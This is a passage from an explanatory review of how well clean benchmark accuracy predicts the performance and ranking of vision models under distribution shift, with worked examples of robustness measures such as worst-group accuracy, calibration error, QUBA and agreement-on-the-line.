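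A gain of ten points on ImageNet went with a gain of about three points on the protein images but only a tenth of a point on the eye images. On four of the six datasets, designs newer than VGG, a network from 2014, brought little or no improvement.

The networks span only about 13 points of ImageNet accuracy, which explains some of the low correlations. The nearly flat slopes are better evidence than the correlations that progress on ImageNet did not carry over.

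On EuroSAT, all the networks above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%, which left little room for improvement. Scores on the eye images could still improve, and better training and more data raised them when a better ImageNet network did not. With larger images, extra training data and more varied distortions, a ResNet-50 reached 0.896 on a measure of agreement with doctors, where 1 is perfect. The deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890 with the same kinds of changes, and the winner of a public competition reached 0.936.

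The choice of score can affect the conclusion. For melanoma, Fang and colleagues found a stronger relation with ImageNet accuracy when they scored models by accuracy instead of the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

Earlier work found that ImageNet accuracy closely tracked accuracy after fine-tuning, but all 12 datasets it tested consisted of images from the web. Fang and colleagues reproduced that result on CIFAR-10 with their own procedure, so the procedure is unlikely to explain why their other results differ from the earlier ones. They suspect that ImageNet accuracy is a good predictor mainly for other web images.

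Fang and colleagues trained each network on data from the same source as its final test, so their experiment doesn't measure shifted accuracy in the usual sense. On the camera-trap data, for example, they used only locations that also appeared in training. Their flat fit for satellite images is therefore compatible with Miller and colleagues' close one. A model's score on the task itself can predict its accuracy on later images, even if its ImageNet score can't predict either.

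Stevens (2025) studied the same question in *BioBench*, using newer models and nine ecology tasks, from identifying plankton to recognising animal behaviour in drone videos. Stevens kept the learned features of all 46 models fixed and trained only a simple classifier for each task. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in average scores. The rank correlation was 0.55 for all models and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet. The 95% interval for the 0.42 runs from 0.15 to 0.65, so the lower correlation among the leading models could be due to chance. Another passage in the paper gives 0.82 and 0.55 for what seems to be the same comparison.

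Stevens concludes that ImageNet puts a pair of models in the wrong order about 22% of the time overall and 30% of the time among the leading models. These figures come from applying the formula (1 − ρ) ÷ 2 to Spearman's rank correlation, but the formula is correct for Kendall's, not Spearman's. If the scores were normally distributed, the correct figures would be about 31% and 36%.

ImageNet accuracy tracks the ecology average more closely when only the strongest model of each family is compared. Across the 11 family leaders that Stevens lists, the rank correlation between the two is 0.92, and the top two models are the same on both measures. But models with equal ImageNet accuracy can still differ widely on the ecology tasks. DINOv2 averages 41.7 on them and AIMv2 averages 36.9, though both score 86.7% on ImageNet. BioCLIP 2, which specialises in biology, also averages 41.7, with an ImageNet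 accuracy of only 80.0%.

### Medical models at many sites

When a model does badly at one new hospital, that result alone doesn't show whether the model has a general weakness or the hospital is unusual. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) compared 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents, and 24 of the institutions had contributed no training data. The models had to outline three regions of a brain tumour in MRI scans of 2,625 patients. To protect privacy, most hospitals kept their scans and ran the models themselves.

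The score was the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between a model's outline A and an expert's outline B:

Dice = 2 × (area shared by A and B) ÷ (area of A + area of B).

The overlap score is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. For 3D scans, it uses volumes instead of areas. Two experts' outlines typically score about 0.83 against each other on this task.

The leading models had similar scores at each hospital, but scores varied much more between hospitals. The top-ranked model had a median score above 0.9 at most hospitals but failed badly on some patients, including some at hospitals that had supplied training data. A hospital choosing among the leading models would therefore gain more from checking how well any of them works on its own patients than from picking the top-ranked one.

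The ranking seems to have held at least in part. Of the 41 models, 36 came from an earlier competition with a smaller and less varied test set, and five were new. The best three new models ranked 7th to 9th, so the leading models from the earlier competition stayed ahead of them. The comparison is only between the two groups, and the order among the leaders could still have changed.

The models in the study also mistook signs of another disease for swelling around the tumour and overlooked small tumours separate from the main one. Testing them on scans with added corruptions, such as noise or blur, would probably not have revealed these errors.

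But Zenk and colleagues often couldn't explain why a model did badly at a particular hospital, because they lacked details of the patients and scanners. An organiser also inspected the reference outlines for 1,201 cases and found major errors in 125, though removing those cases did not significantly change the results. Many hospitals had started from outlines drawn by existing models and corrected them by hand, which may favour models that make similar outlines.

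Pathology researchers have studied why models have trouble with new hospitals. Many now use foundation models, large networks that learn general features from many slides for use in several tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduces a "robustness index" for such models. The index compares how often images with similar features share a biological class with how often they share a medical centre. All ten models in the study strongly encoded the centre. When a classifier built on these features made a mistake, it tended to confuse an image with images of other classes from the same centre.

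According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), only one of the ten models, Virchow2, had an index above 1, meaning that its features reflected biology more strongly than the medical centre. For all but one model, the centre could be identified from the features with 93–99% accuracy. In a later comparison of 20 models, those trained on more data were generally more robust (correlation 0.69), but correcting for stain and centre did not remove the losses at new centres.

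Models also differ in how strongly their features reflect the medical centre a slide came from. On skin cancer slides, *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) measured how clearly each model's features separate the centres, and found values from 0.028 for KEEP to 0.686 for PLIP. A clean test at familiar centres can hide these differences because centre-specific features may still help there. These studies identify a reason rankings could change at a new hospital, but measuring features does not test whether rankings actually change.

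Model rankings can look more stable when the defects are simulated. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four small models on seven medical datasets, then altered the test images with noise, blur, compression and similar changes. ZACH-ViT had the best average rank on both clean and altered images, and TransMIL was second on both. But none of these changes imitates another hospital's staining, so the models might still rank differently on data like Camelyon17's.

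### Roads and bad weather

A self-driving car has to locate other road users as well as recognise them. A 3D detector draws a box around each car, pedestrian or cyclist, using cameras, a laser scanner (LiDAR) or both. The usual score is average precision (AP), which is high if the detector finds most objects with few false alarms.

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested 24 detectors on corrupted versions of three driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. The study used 27 types of corruption, each at five severities. They include weather, sensor noise and problems specific to driving, such as misalignment between the camera and laser scanner. The study measured the relative loss of AP, which is one minus the retention ratio.

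Dong and colleagues found that detectors' robustness to corruptions was highly correlated with their clean accuracy, so the ranking on clean data broadly held. Differences between sensors may explain part of this correlation. The task is harder for camera-only detectors even on clean data, because cameras don't measure depth directly, and these detectors were also extremely vulnerable to corrupted images. Clean accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to which of two laser-based detectors is more robust. They also caution that average scores aren't directly comparable across sensor types, because each type faced a different set of corruptions.

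Detectors that combine both sensors were more robust overall, but those more robust to corrupted images tended to be less robust to corrupted point clouds. The best choice among them therefore depends on which sensor is more likely to fail.

*Robo3D* (2023) tested detectors and segmentation models, which label every point in a scan, under eight corruptions caused by bad weather, external disturbances and sensor failure. It reports that models with promising results on standard benchmarks may be vulnerable to these corruptions. This finding concerns lost accuracy, which can occur whether or not the models' ranking changes.

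Newer work still relies heavily on artificial corruptions. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) applies several of them to nuScenes to test detectors that combine cameras and laser scanners. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses the 27 corruptions of Dong and colleagues. It scores detectors only on cars for KITTI but averages over object classes for nuScenes, so detectors may rank differently on the two datasets even if they are equally robust on both.

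Data from real bad weather is harder to collect and interpret. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes DENSE, a dataset from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe. It has about 12,000 samples from the road, some in real fog with visibility of 20 to 100 metres, and another 1,500 from a fog chamber.

Dong and colleagues point out that bad-weather datasets usually come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the large training datasets. If a detector does worse on them, the cause could be the fog, an unfamiliar street or a different laser scanner. Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by controlling the conditions in a fog chamber, but they can't reproduce ordinary traffic there.

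Dong and colleagues report that detectors performed consistently in simulated and real bad weather. This supports using simulated fog to estimate how much accuracy a detector will lose. The support is weaker for ranking detectors with similar scores, since a small difference between simulated and real fog could change their order. To test whether the clean ranking holds in real fog, researchers would need to run the same detectors on clear and foggy recordings from the same vehicle on the same roads.

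## Other measures proposed alongside clean accuracy

The most reliable way to compare two models for a new hospital or road is to test both on labelled data from that place. Such data are often expensive or don't exist yet, so researchers have proposed other measures to report alongside clean accuracy. A measure helps choose between models only if it differs between those that clean accuracy can't separate, and if that difference is relevant to the data they will be used on. Most of the proposed measures meet the first condition, but there is much less evidence about whether they meet the second.

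### Harder test sets

When scores are too close to tell models apart, one remedy is a harder test. ImageNet-C has been used this way since 2019, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that it no longer works for current models. Scores on it have levelled off, and models trained on web images have probably already seen its corruptions, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures.

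The leading scores on ImageNet-C are close together but well below 100%. Figures from Hesse and colleagues imply that EVA02-B/14, SwinV2-B and ConvNeXtV2-B classify about 71%, 70% and 69% of the corrupted images correctly. Each score is based on 75 altered versions of 50,000 photographs, so even a one-point gap is larger than sampling error, and ImageNet-C can still rank such models.

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think these corruptions are no longer a shift for web-trained models. They searched LAION-400M for the names of the corruptions and easily found similar pictures. Using the features of a CLIP network, they also measured a distance of about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, but about 70 between LAION and their own new test set. Finally, models scored much lower on the new set.

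The third reason is weak, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. A sticker over a dog's head makes the dog harder to recognise even for a model trained on pictures with stickers. Some evidence also suggests that exposure is not the main explanation for high scores. Web-trained vision-language models retain more of their accuracy on renditions than ordinary classifiers do, but Hesse and colleagues found almost no difference on ImageNet-C. If web training made ImageNet-C easy, the web-trained models should retain more of their accuracy there too.

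LAION-C has six distortions that rarely occur on the web: a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, digital glitches, bent vertical lines, overlaid geometric shapes, stickers, and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each has five intensity levels. The test has only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and tool, so that people can take it too. Li and colleagues checked the photographs by hand to make sure none shows objects from two classes, which avoids one of ImageNet's labelling problems.

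Among 58 vision models, many that score alike on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C differ widely on the new set, LAION-C. For nine models pre-trained on a larger LAION collection, LAION-C scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on other shifted test sets. The 27-point figure overstates how well LAION-C separates models if it includes differences between intensity levels. The main comparison is with ImageNet-C rather than clean accuracy, so it isn't direct evidence that LAION-C separates models with equal clean scores.

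LAION-C may not stay useful for long. Li and colleagues had 19 students classify the same kinds of images in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each one, and the best models already matched or beat the best students. Scores could also level off far below 100%. The researchers set the highest intensity so that either people or one particular vision transformer did no better than chance. If nobody can recognise the objects at that level, a model that is perfect on the other four levels would average only

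(4 × 100% + 6.25%) ÷ 5 = 81%.

The set is large enough to establish a difference of 3 points between two models, but the leaders may well be closer than that.

It is also unclear how useful a high score is in practice. Cameras don't produce mosaics, and Li and colleagues offer the set as a stand-in for unforeseen difficulties. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to ordinary corruptions was a poor predictor of accuracy on newly collected photographs, and the distortions in this set are even less like ordinary photographs than those corruptions are.

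### Raising the severity step by step

Most corruption benchmarks average over severities. In an invented example, two models have the same average but suit different conditions:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 63% |
| Model B | 75% | 70% | 65% | 55% | 50% | 63% |

Model A is the better choice for light snow and model B for a blizzard.

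To find such differences, *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. For each of 100 ImageNet categories and 14 shifts, the researchers trained a small addition to the generator that works like a slider. At zero, the generator produces an ordinary picture of, say, a bus. Moving the slider up covers the same scene in more and more snow. The addition stays off during the first quarter of generation, so the bus roughly keeps its shape and position. Eight of the shifts are styles, such as painting, cartoon and tattoo, and six are conditions, such as snow, fog and dust.

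For each picture, the failure point is the lowest slider setting s at which the classifier gives a wrong answer:

s = min{S : f(X(S)) ≠ c},

where X(S) is the picture at setting S, f(X(S)) is the classifier's answer and c is the correct category. Counting the failure points at each setting gives a profile of the model instead of a single average.

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. As pictures became more like paintings, an ordinary vision transformer at first lost less accuracy than models with other designs, but at high settings it lost more. Under the cartoon style, the models kept the same order throughout. Failures under snow accumulated gradually, while those under the cartoon style clustered around a setting of 1.5.

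The benchmark also separates models with similar clean accuracy. Dünkel and colleagues summarise robustness as the accuracy a model loses under the shifts divided by the accuracy AlexNet loses, so lower scores are better. VMamba, a newer type of network called a state-space model, scored 0.574, DeiT3, a transformer with a modern training recipe, scored 0.610, and ConvNeXt scored 0.686. The three have comparable ImageNet accuracies, and ConvNeXt's is higher than DeiT3's. How a network first learned its features made a larger difference. One vision transformer scored 0.926 after ordinary training on ImageNet, but 0.636 when it had first learned from the same images without labels by the DINO method. These scores again average over severities, so they don't show at which severity each model fails.

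A failure point is hard to interpret when the correct label becomes doubtful. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that failures under the cartoon style may be so abrupt because "comic book" is an ImageNet category. A classifier that answers "comic book" for a cartoon bus may still recognise the bus. The definition also counts only the first failure, so a chance error at a low setting has the same effect as a permanent loss of recognition.

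At high settings the generator may no longer draw the right object, so Dünkel and colleagues filter the generated pictures using CLIP and DINOv2. In a user study, about 1% of the remaining pictures did not show their category. But the filter may also remove pictures that are merely hard for networks like these two, which could favour related models such as DINO.

The generated weather also reduced accuracy less than real weather did. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs of ten object categories and tested it on generated and real bad-weather pictures. On the generated pictures, its accuracy stayed at about 95% up to a setting of 1.5 and fell from 2.0 onwards, but it was always higher than on the real photographs. The researchers think the real photographs also differ in other ways, such as image quality. If so, the generated pictures isolate the effect of the weather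 better but underestimate the total loss of accuracy.

### How retention ratios favour weak models

The retention ratio divides shifted accuracy by clean accuracy, so a model can improve its ratio by doing worse on clean data. For example, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero compared four small networks on medical images, each trained on only 50 images per class. ABMIL had the highest average retention on corrupted images, 0.96 compared with 0.92 for ZACH-ViT, but ZACH-ViT had better scores on most datasets. The table gives four of the seven datasets. The ratios use macro F1 instead of accuracy, but the calculation is the same.

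| Dataset | ABMIL, clean | ABMIL, corrupted | Ratio | ZACH-ViT, clean | ZACH-ViT, corrupted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.219 | 0.217 | 0.99 | 0.304 | 0.255 | 0.84 |
| Organs in CT scans | 0.224 | 0.209 | 0.93 | 0.388 | 0.334 | 0.86 |
| Colon tissue | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.98 | 0.461 | 0.443 | 0.96 |
| Blood cells | 0.232 | 0.214 | 0.92 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.94 |

On the retinal scans, ABMIL retains 99% of its score, but that score was already close to the roughly 0.25 expected from random guessing among the four classes, so it had little room to fall. ZACH-ViT loses 16% of its score but still scores higher than ABMIL on the corrupted scans.

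The same thing happened with deliberate attacks. Under a simple one-step attack, ABMIL retained the largest share of its clean score (0.31, compared with 0.23 for ZACH-ViT), but on the attacked images it ranked worst on average of the four networks and ZACH-ViT ranked best. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero warn that a model may retain a large share because its clean score was low.

Subtracting the chance level from both scores removes part of the problem. Suppose that, on a task with two equally common classes, one model falls from 60% to 57% and another from 95% to 87%. Their plain ratios are 95% and 92%, which favours the first model. After subtracting the 50% chance level, the first retains 7 of 10 points (70%) and the second 37 of 45 (82%).

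Even with this correction, the ratio still depends on clean accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, it rises with clean accuracy among ordinary models, so it favours strong models instead. The direction of the bias depends on the shift, and a ratio is safe to interpret only alongside the two scores used to compute it. Effective robustness avoids this problem but requires a trend that fits the data well.

### Accuracy in the worst group

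An average can also hide a group of items on which a model does badly. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of a model's accuracies over a list of groups, such as combinations of label and background. Suppose that a clean test set is 90% majority and 10% minority:

| Model | Majority | Minority | Clean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 75% | 93% | 75% |
| Q | 98% | 48% | 93% | 48% |

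Clean accuracy can't separate P from Q, however many test items there are, but worst-group accuracy can.

Real models show such differences when a spurious feature separates the groups, as on Waterbirds. But on the FMoW satellite images, accuracy in the worst region follows clean accuracy so closely that it hardly changes the ranking of models. It still gives a more realistic idea than clean accuracy of how well the models work in that region.

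Worst-group accuracy requires someone to define the groups and label every test item with its group. If a model fails on a group that nobody has defined, such as one of the subsets that OODSelect finds, its worst-group score can still be high.

Small groups also make the score unreliable. For a group of 50 items and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is about ±12 points. Taking the minimum biases the score downward, because the lowest group score is often low partly by chance. If a model were truly 80% accurate in each of ten groups and the test had 100 items per group, its worst-group score would average about 74%. The bias grows with the number of groups, so scores are comparable only between models tested on the same groups.

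### Confidence, classes and visual cues

Hesse and colleagues measured several qualities that accuracy leaves out. Two models with the same clean accuracy can differ greatly in them:

| Quality | ResNet-50 | CLIP-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0021 | 0.0110 |
| Class balance | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Object focus | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Shape bias | 0.22 | 0.60 |

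**Calibration.** A classifier gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. It is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers that it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total. A model that is 80% accurate and always 99% confident has an ECE of 0.19. Hesse and colleagues combine the ECE with a variant that also averages over all 1,000 categories. Most of these receive almost no probability for a given picture, which is why the values in the table are so small.

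A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is 80% accurate and reports a confidence of 0.8 for every picture has an ECE of zero. Good calibration on clean data is also a poor predictor of accuracy on shifted data. Across the 326 models, those with larger calibration errors were slightly more robust to changes of domain.

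**Class balance** combines one minus the standard deviation of accuracy across categories with the same calculation for average confidence. It shows when a model reaches a good average accuracy by doing very well on some categories and badly on others. However, a model with equally poor accuracy and equally low confidence on every category would have perfect balance. The measure doesn't penalize uniformly low confidence, which may partly explain why models with better class balance tended to have larger calibration errors.

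**Object focus** tests how much a model relies on the background. Each test picture is given a new background from another picture, either of the same category or of a random one. Object focus is one minus the drop in accuracy from same-category to random-category backgrounds. ResNet-50 and CLIP-L/14 score almost the same, and most other models are close to them (mean 0.93, standard deviation 0.02). Object focus is strongly correlated with clean accuracy, so it adds little information when clean scores are already close together.

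Tests of **shape bias** use pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the surface. Answers that match neither don't count, so a model that answered "cat" for 6 pictures, "elephant" for 4 and something else for 990 would have a shape bias of 0.6, although it recognised almost nothing.

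Models with a high shape bias tended to do better on Hesse and colleagues' five shifted test sets. But three of those sets remove or replace surface texture, which almost inevitably favours such models. Hesse and colleagues note that more shape bias isn't always better, since some tasks depend on texture. Recognising diseased tissue could be one of them.

### Agreement with human errors

Two equally accurate models can also fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues compare the errors of models with those of people through a measure called error consistency. Let p and q be the accuracies of a person and a model. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share

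e = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

of the pictures. If the observed share is o, then

κ = (o − e) ÷ (1 − e).

A κ of 1 means the two fail on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means their failures coincide only as often as expected by chance. Suppose a person and two models are all 80% accurate, so the agreement expected by chance, e, is 0.68. If the first model is right or wrong together with the person on 90% of the pictures, its κ is 0.69. If the second model does so on 70%, its κ is only 0.06.

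This measure is appealing because people handle many shifts well, so a model that makes the same mistakes as people may be using similar cues. It can also help users anticipate the model's mistakes. But collecting the human answers is laborious. Li and colleagues needed 11,400 trials in a darkened room. The results also depend on how long people are allowed to look at each image.

High agreement also stops being a sensible goal once models are better than people. A perfect classifier agrees with an 80% accurate person on 80% of the pictures, exactly as often as expected by chance, so its κ is 0. κ also ignores what the wrong answers are, so a person who mistakes a wolf for a dog and a model that mistakes it for a bottle count as consistent.

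### Combining the qualities into one score

Hesse and colleagues combine nine qualities into a score called QUBA (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy). If s_i is a model's value for quality i, μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of that quality across models, and w_i is its weight, then

QUBA = [sum of w_i × (s_i − μ_i) ÷ σ_i] ÷ (sum of w_i).

The sign is reversed for calibration error and the number of parameters, where lower is better. To limit the effect of extreme models, the means and standard deviations leave out the top and bottom 10%. ViT-B/16, an ordinary vision transformer, illustrates the calculation:

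| Quality | Value | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance from mean, in standard deviations | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.03 | +0.33 | 1 | +0.33 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 1/3 | −0.03 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.23 | +0.57 | 1/3 | +0.19 |
| OOD robustness | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.15 | −0.07 | 1/3 | −0.02 |
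| Calibration error | 0.0034 | 0.0045 | 0.0027 | +0.41 | 1 | +0.41 |
| Class balance | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.02 | +0.50 | 1 | +0.50 |
| Object focus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1/2 | 0.00 |
| Shape bias | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.08 | +1.13 | 1/2 | +0.56 |
| Parameters (millions) | 86 | 55 | 43 | −0.72 | 1 | −0.72 |

The contributions add up to 1.22 and the weights to 6, so the score is 0.20. ViT-B/16 is slightly better than the average model and ranks 124th of 326.

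Hesse and colleagues chose the default weights, which reflect strong judgements, and invite users to change them. Accuracy and size have equal weights, so three points of accuracy count as much as 43 million parameters. The three kinds of robustness together count as much as class balance alone.

The comparison between ResNet-50 and CLIP-L/14 depends on these choices. The two models have the same accuracy, and CLIP-L/14 is better on every other quality except calibration and size. But it has 427 million parameters, nearly nine standard deviations above the mean, and its QUBA score is −0.65, compared with −0.31 for ResNet-50. If we recalculate the scores from the published values without size, CLIP-L/14 gets roughly +1 and ResNet-50 roughly −0.6. A phone developer may prefer the ranking that includes size, while a hospital with its own servers may prefer the one that leaves it out. The parameter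 count also includes CLIP's text network, which a user with a fixed list of categories has to run only once.

Hesse and colleagues tested how stable the ranking is. When they computed the means and standard deviations from random subsets of 100 models, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.97. Doubling the weight of one quality or group of qualities usually changed the top five only a little, although the Hiera models dominated when the weight of class balance was doubled. Neither test covers a user who doesn't care about one of the qualities.

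The choice of test can matter more than the weights. Hesse and colleagues normally measure adversarial robustness with two standard attacks. When they replaced these with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, all five leading models changed. Nearly every ordinary model failed under AutoAttack, so the standard deviation shrank to 0.03. One specially trained ConvNeXt model, whose clean accuracy is only 76%, retained 72% of that accuracy, about 23 standard deviations above the mean. Even with a weight of one third, this result contributes about 1.26 of the model's total score of 1.45.

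Hesse and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack is a poor fit for their benchmark. The result also shows that a quality on which nearly all models are alike can dominate the ranking in scores like QUBA as soon as a few models stand out. A user with a particular purpose would learn more from the nine separate values, perhaps with a minimum for each important one.

### Estimating shifted accuracy without labels

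Unlabelled pictures from a new camera or hospital are usually much easier to get than labelled ones. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that they are often enough to estimate shifted accuracy. Their method uses agreement, the share of pictures for which two networks give the same answer, whether it is right or wrong. It works as follows:

1. Take several networks trained on the same data, a labelled clean test set and unlabelled pictures from the new source.
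2. For every pair of networks, measure agreement on the clean pictures and on the new ones.
3. Plot each pair as a dot on probit axes and fit a line, probit(shifted agreement) = a × probit(clean agreement) + b.
4. Check how closely the dots follow the line. If the fit is very good, clean and shifted accuracy usually lie near a line with almost the same a and b.
5. Use this line to turn each network's clean accuracy into an estimate of its shifted accuracy.

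On ImageNet-V2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an offset of −0.274. A network with 80% clean accuracy has a probit of 0.842, so its estimated probit on ImageNet-V2 is 0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274 = 0.544, which corresponds to an accuracy of 70.7%. Fitting a line to the actual accuracies instead, which requires labels, gives an estimate of 68.7%.

This simple version can't separate models with equal clean accuracy, because it gives them the same estimate. A refined version also uses how often each network agrees with the others. For networks i and j,

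average of their shifted probits = probit(shifted agreement) + a × [average of their clean probits − probit(clean agreement)].

Each pair gives one such equation, so three or more networks give enough equations to solve for the unknown shifted accuracies. In an invented example, three networks have 90% clean accuracy and every pair agrees on 90% of the clean pictures, so the term in square brackets is zero. On the new pictures, the first and second networks agree on 85%, the first and third on 80%, and the second and third on 75%. The estimated shifted accuracies are 88.6% for the first network, 80.8% for the second and 68.4% for the third, with higher estimates for networks that agree more with the others.

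Baek and colleagues tested the method on 50 ImageNet models and at least 150 models for each of the other datasets. The table compares the fit of the two lines with the average error of the refined estimates.

| Shifted test set | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Average error of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 points |
| FMoW satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 points |
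| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 points |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.5 points |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 points |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 points |

The method does badly on Camelyon17 because networks with the same clean accuracy can score very differently at the new hospital, so no line can give the right estimate for all of them. The refined version reduces the average error there from 8.3 points to 5.5, which is still too large for choosing between good models. But users can see from the poor fit of the agreement line, without any labels, that the estimates may be unreliable. Methods that rely only on a model's confidence don't provide this check.

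The warning isn't completely reliable. Both lines fit extremely well on CIFAR-10.2, but their slopes differ (0.768 for accuracy and 0.839 for agreement), and the estimates are off by nearly four points. Agreement also doesn't detect errors that networks share, so it overestimated accuracy when Liang and colleagues tested it on data with a spurious feature.

Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match in deep networks. Baek and colleagues found that they don't match for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, even when both lines are straight.

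Someone with only one network can use copies saved at different points in its training. Doing this for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-V2 gave an average error of 3.6 points. An error of two to four points is acceptable for deciding whether a model is good enough to use, but it is too large to reliably rank the leading models on ImageNet, which are often less than one point apart.

Another label-free measure needs only one model and altered copies of the test pictures. Deng, Gould and Zheng, in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, rotate each picture or remove its colour, and compare the model's two answers. If p and p′ are its confidences for the original and the altered picture, the effective invariance is

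√(p × p′) if the answers are the same, and 0 if they differ.

With confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 for the same answer, a picture scores 0.6. The model's score is the average over all pictures.

Deng and colleagues tested 150 ImageNet models and found that invariance to rotation correlated strongly with accuracy on both the ordinary test photographs and the renditions in ImageNet-R (0.93 for each). Invariance to the loss of colour correlated more strongly with accuracy on renditions (0.94) than on ordinary photographs (0.87), perhaps because colours vary widely in drawings and toys.

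These correlations come from models ranging from old convolutional networks to modern transformers, so they don't show that invariance can separate models with equal clean accuracy. Among models with a fifth of the original spread in invariance, a correlation of 0.93 would fall to about 0.45, according to the range restriction formula. Overconfidence also raises the score. A model that assigned every image to the same class with full confidence would have a perfect invariance of 1.

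### Predicting individual failures

If a person can check doubtful cases, it matters which answers are wrong as well as how many. Suppose two models each make 100 errors on 1,000 scans, and a doctor reviews the 200 scans on which each model's confidence is lowest. If those scans include 90 of the first model's errors but only 40 of the second's, 10 of the first model's errors and 60 of the second's go unreviewed. The first model is much safer in this arrangement, although both have the same clean accuracy.

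Researchers usually rank a model's answers by the probability it gives to its chosen category. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) adds a second signal that requires no further training. Just before its final layer, a network represents each picture as a list of numbers (768 in ViT-B/16). The paper's method, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which these lists vary most, because the model's confidence already reflects most of the information there. It then measures how far what remains of the list is from what remains of the lists for correctly classified training pictures of the predicted category.

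CANARY converts both signals to a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing them with those of correctly classified clean pictures. If m is the result for confidence and r the result for typicality, the combined score is

w × ln m + (1 − w) × ln r,

with the weight w chosen on clean data. With w = 0.8, an answer with m = 0.5 and r = 0.05 scores −1.15, while one with m = 0.4 and r = 0.6 scores −0.84. The second answer counts as more trustworthy although the model was less confident about it, because the picture looks more like other pictures of the predicted category.

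Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 shifted test sets each: the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. CANARY ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of the 385 cases and was negligibly worse in the other three, but its gains were usually small. On average, the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one rose from 85.4% to 85.5% for ViT-B/16 and from 83.2% to 84.1% for EfficientNet-B4.

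The gains were larger for models whose confidence initially ranked errors less well. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in fine-tuning gained 0.08 and 0.42 points. Clean data were enough to predict which would gain more, because that version's confidence already ranked errors less well on clean data.

CANARY can't detect a mistake if the picture looks typical of the wrong category. If a husky looks exactly like a wolf in a photo, the answer "wolf" would pass both checks. The method also ranks answers without estimating how many are wrong. A hospital that accepts every answer above a threshold set on its old scans could therefore accept too many errors after a shift, even if the ranking is as good as before.

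### The measures compared

| Measure | Data needed | Question it helps to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder test set, such as LAION-C | Labelled altered images | Which model copes best with unfamiliar distortions? | The distortions may be irrelevant in practice, and scores may soon crowd together again |
| Failure points, as in CNS-Bench | The same image at rising severities | How much of a shift can a model tolerate? | Generated images may lose the object or underestimate real damage |
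| Retention ratio | Labelled clean and shifted data | What share of its accuracy does a model keep? | Can favour a model that is worse on both test sets |
| Worst-group accuracy | Labels for category and group | How well does the model serve the group it handles worst? | Misses groups that nobody has defined, and is unreliable for small groups |
| Calibration error | Labelled data and confidences | Does confidence match accuracy on average? | Can be zero even if confidence doesn't distinguish right from wrong answers |
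| Class balance | Labelled data and confidences | Does the model treat all categories alike? | Rewards equally poor results |
| Object focus | Images with exchanged backgrounds | How much does the model rely on the background? | Hardly differs between models |
| Shape bias | Images with conflicting shape and texture | Does the model rely on shape or texture? | Ignores answers that match neither, and more isn't always better |
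| Error consistency | Human and model answers to the same images | Does the model fail where people fail? | Loses its value as a goal when models outperform people |
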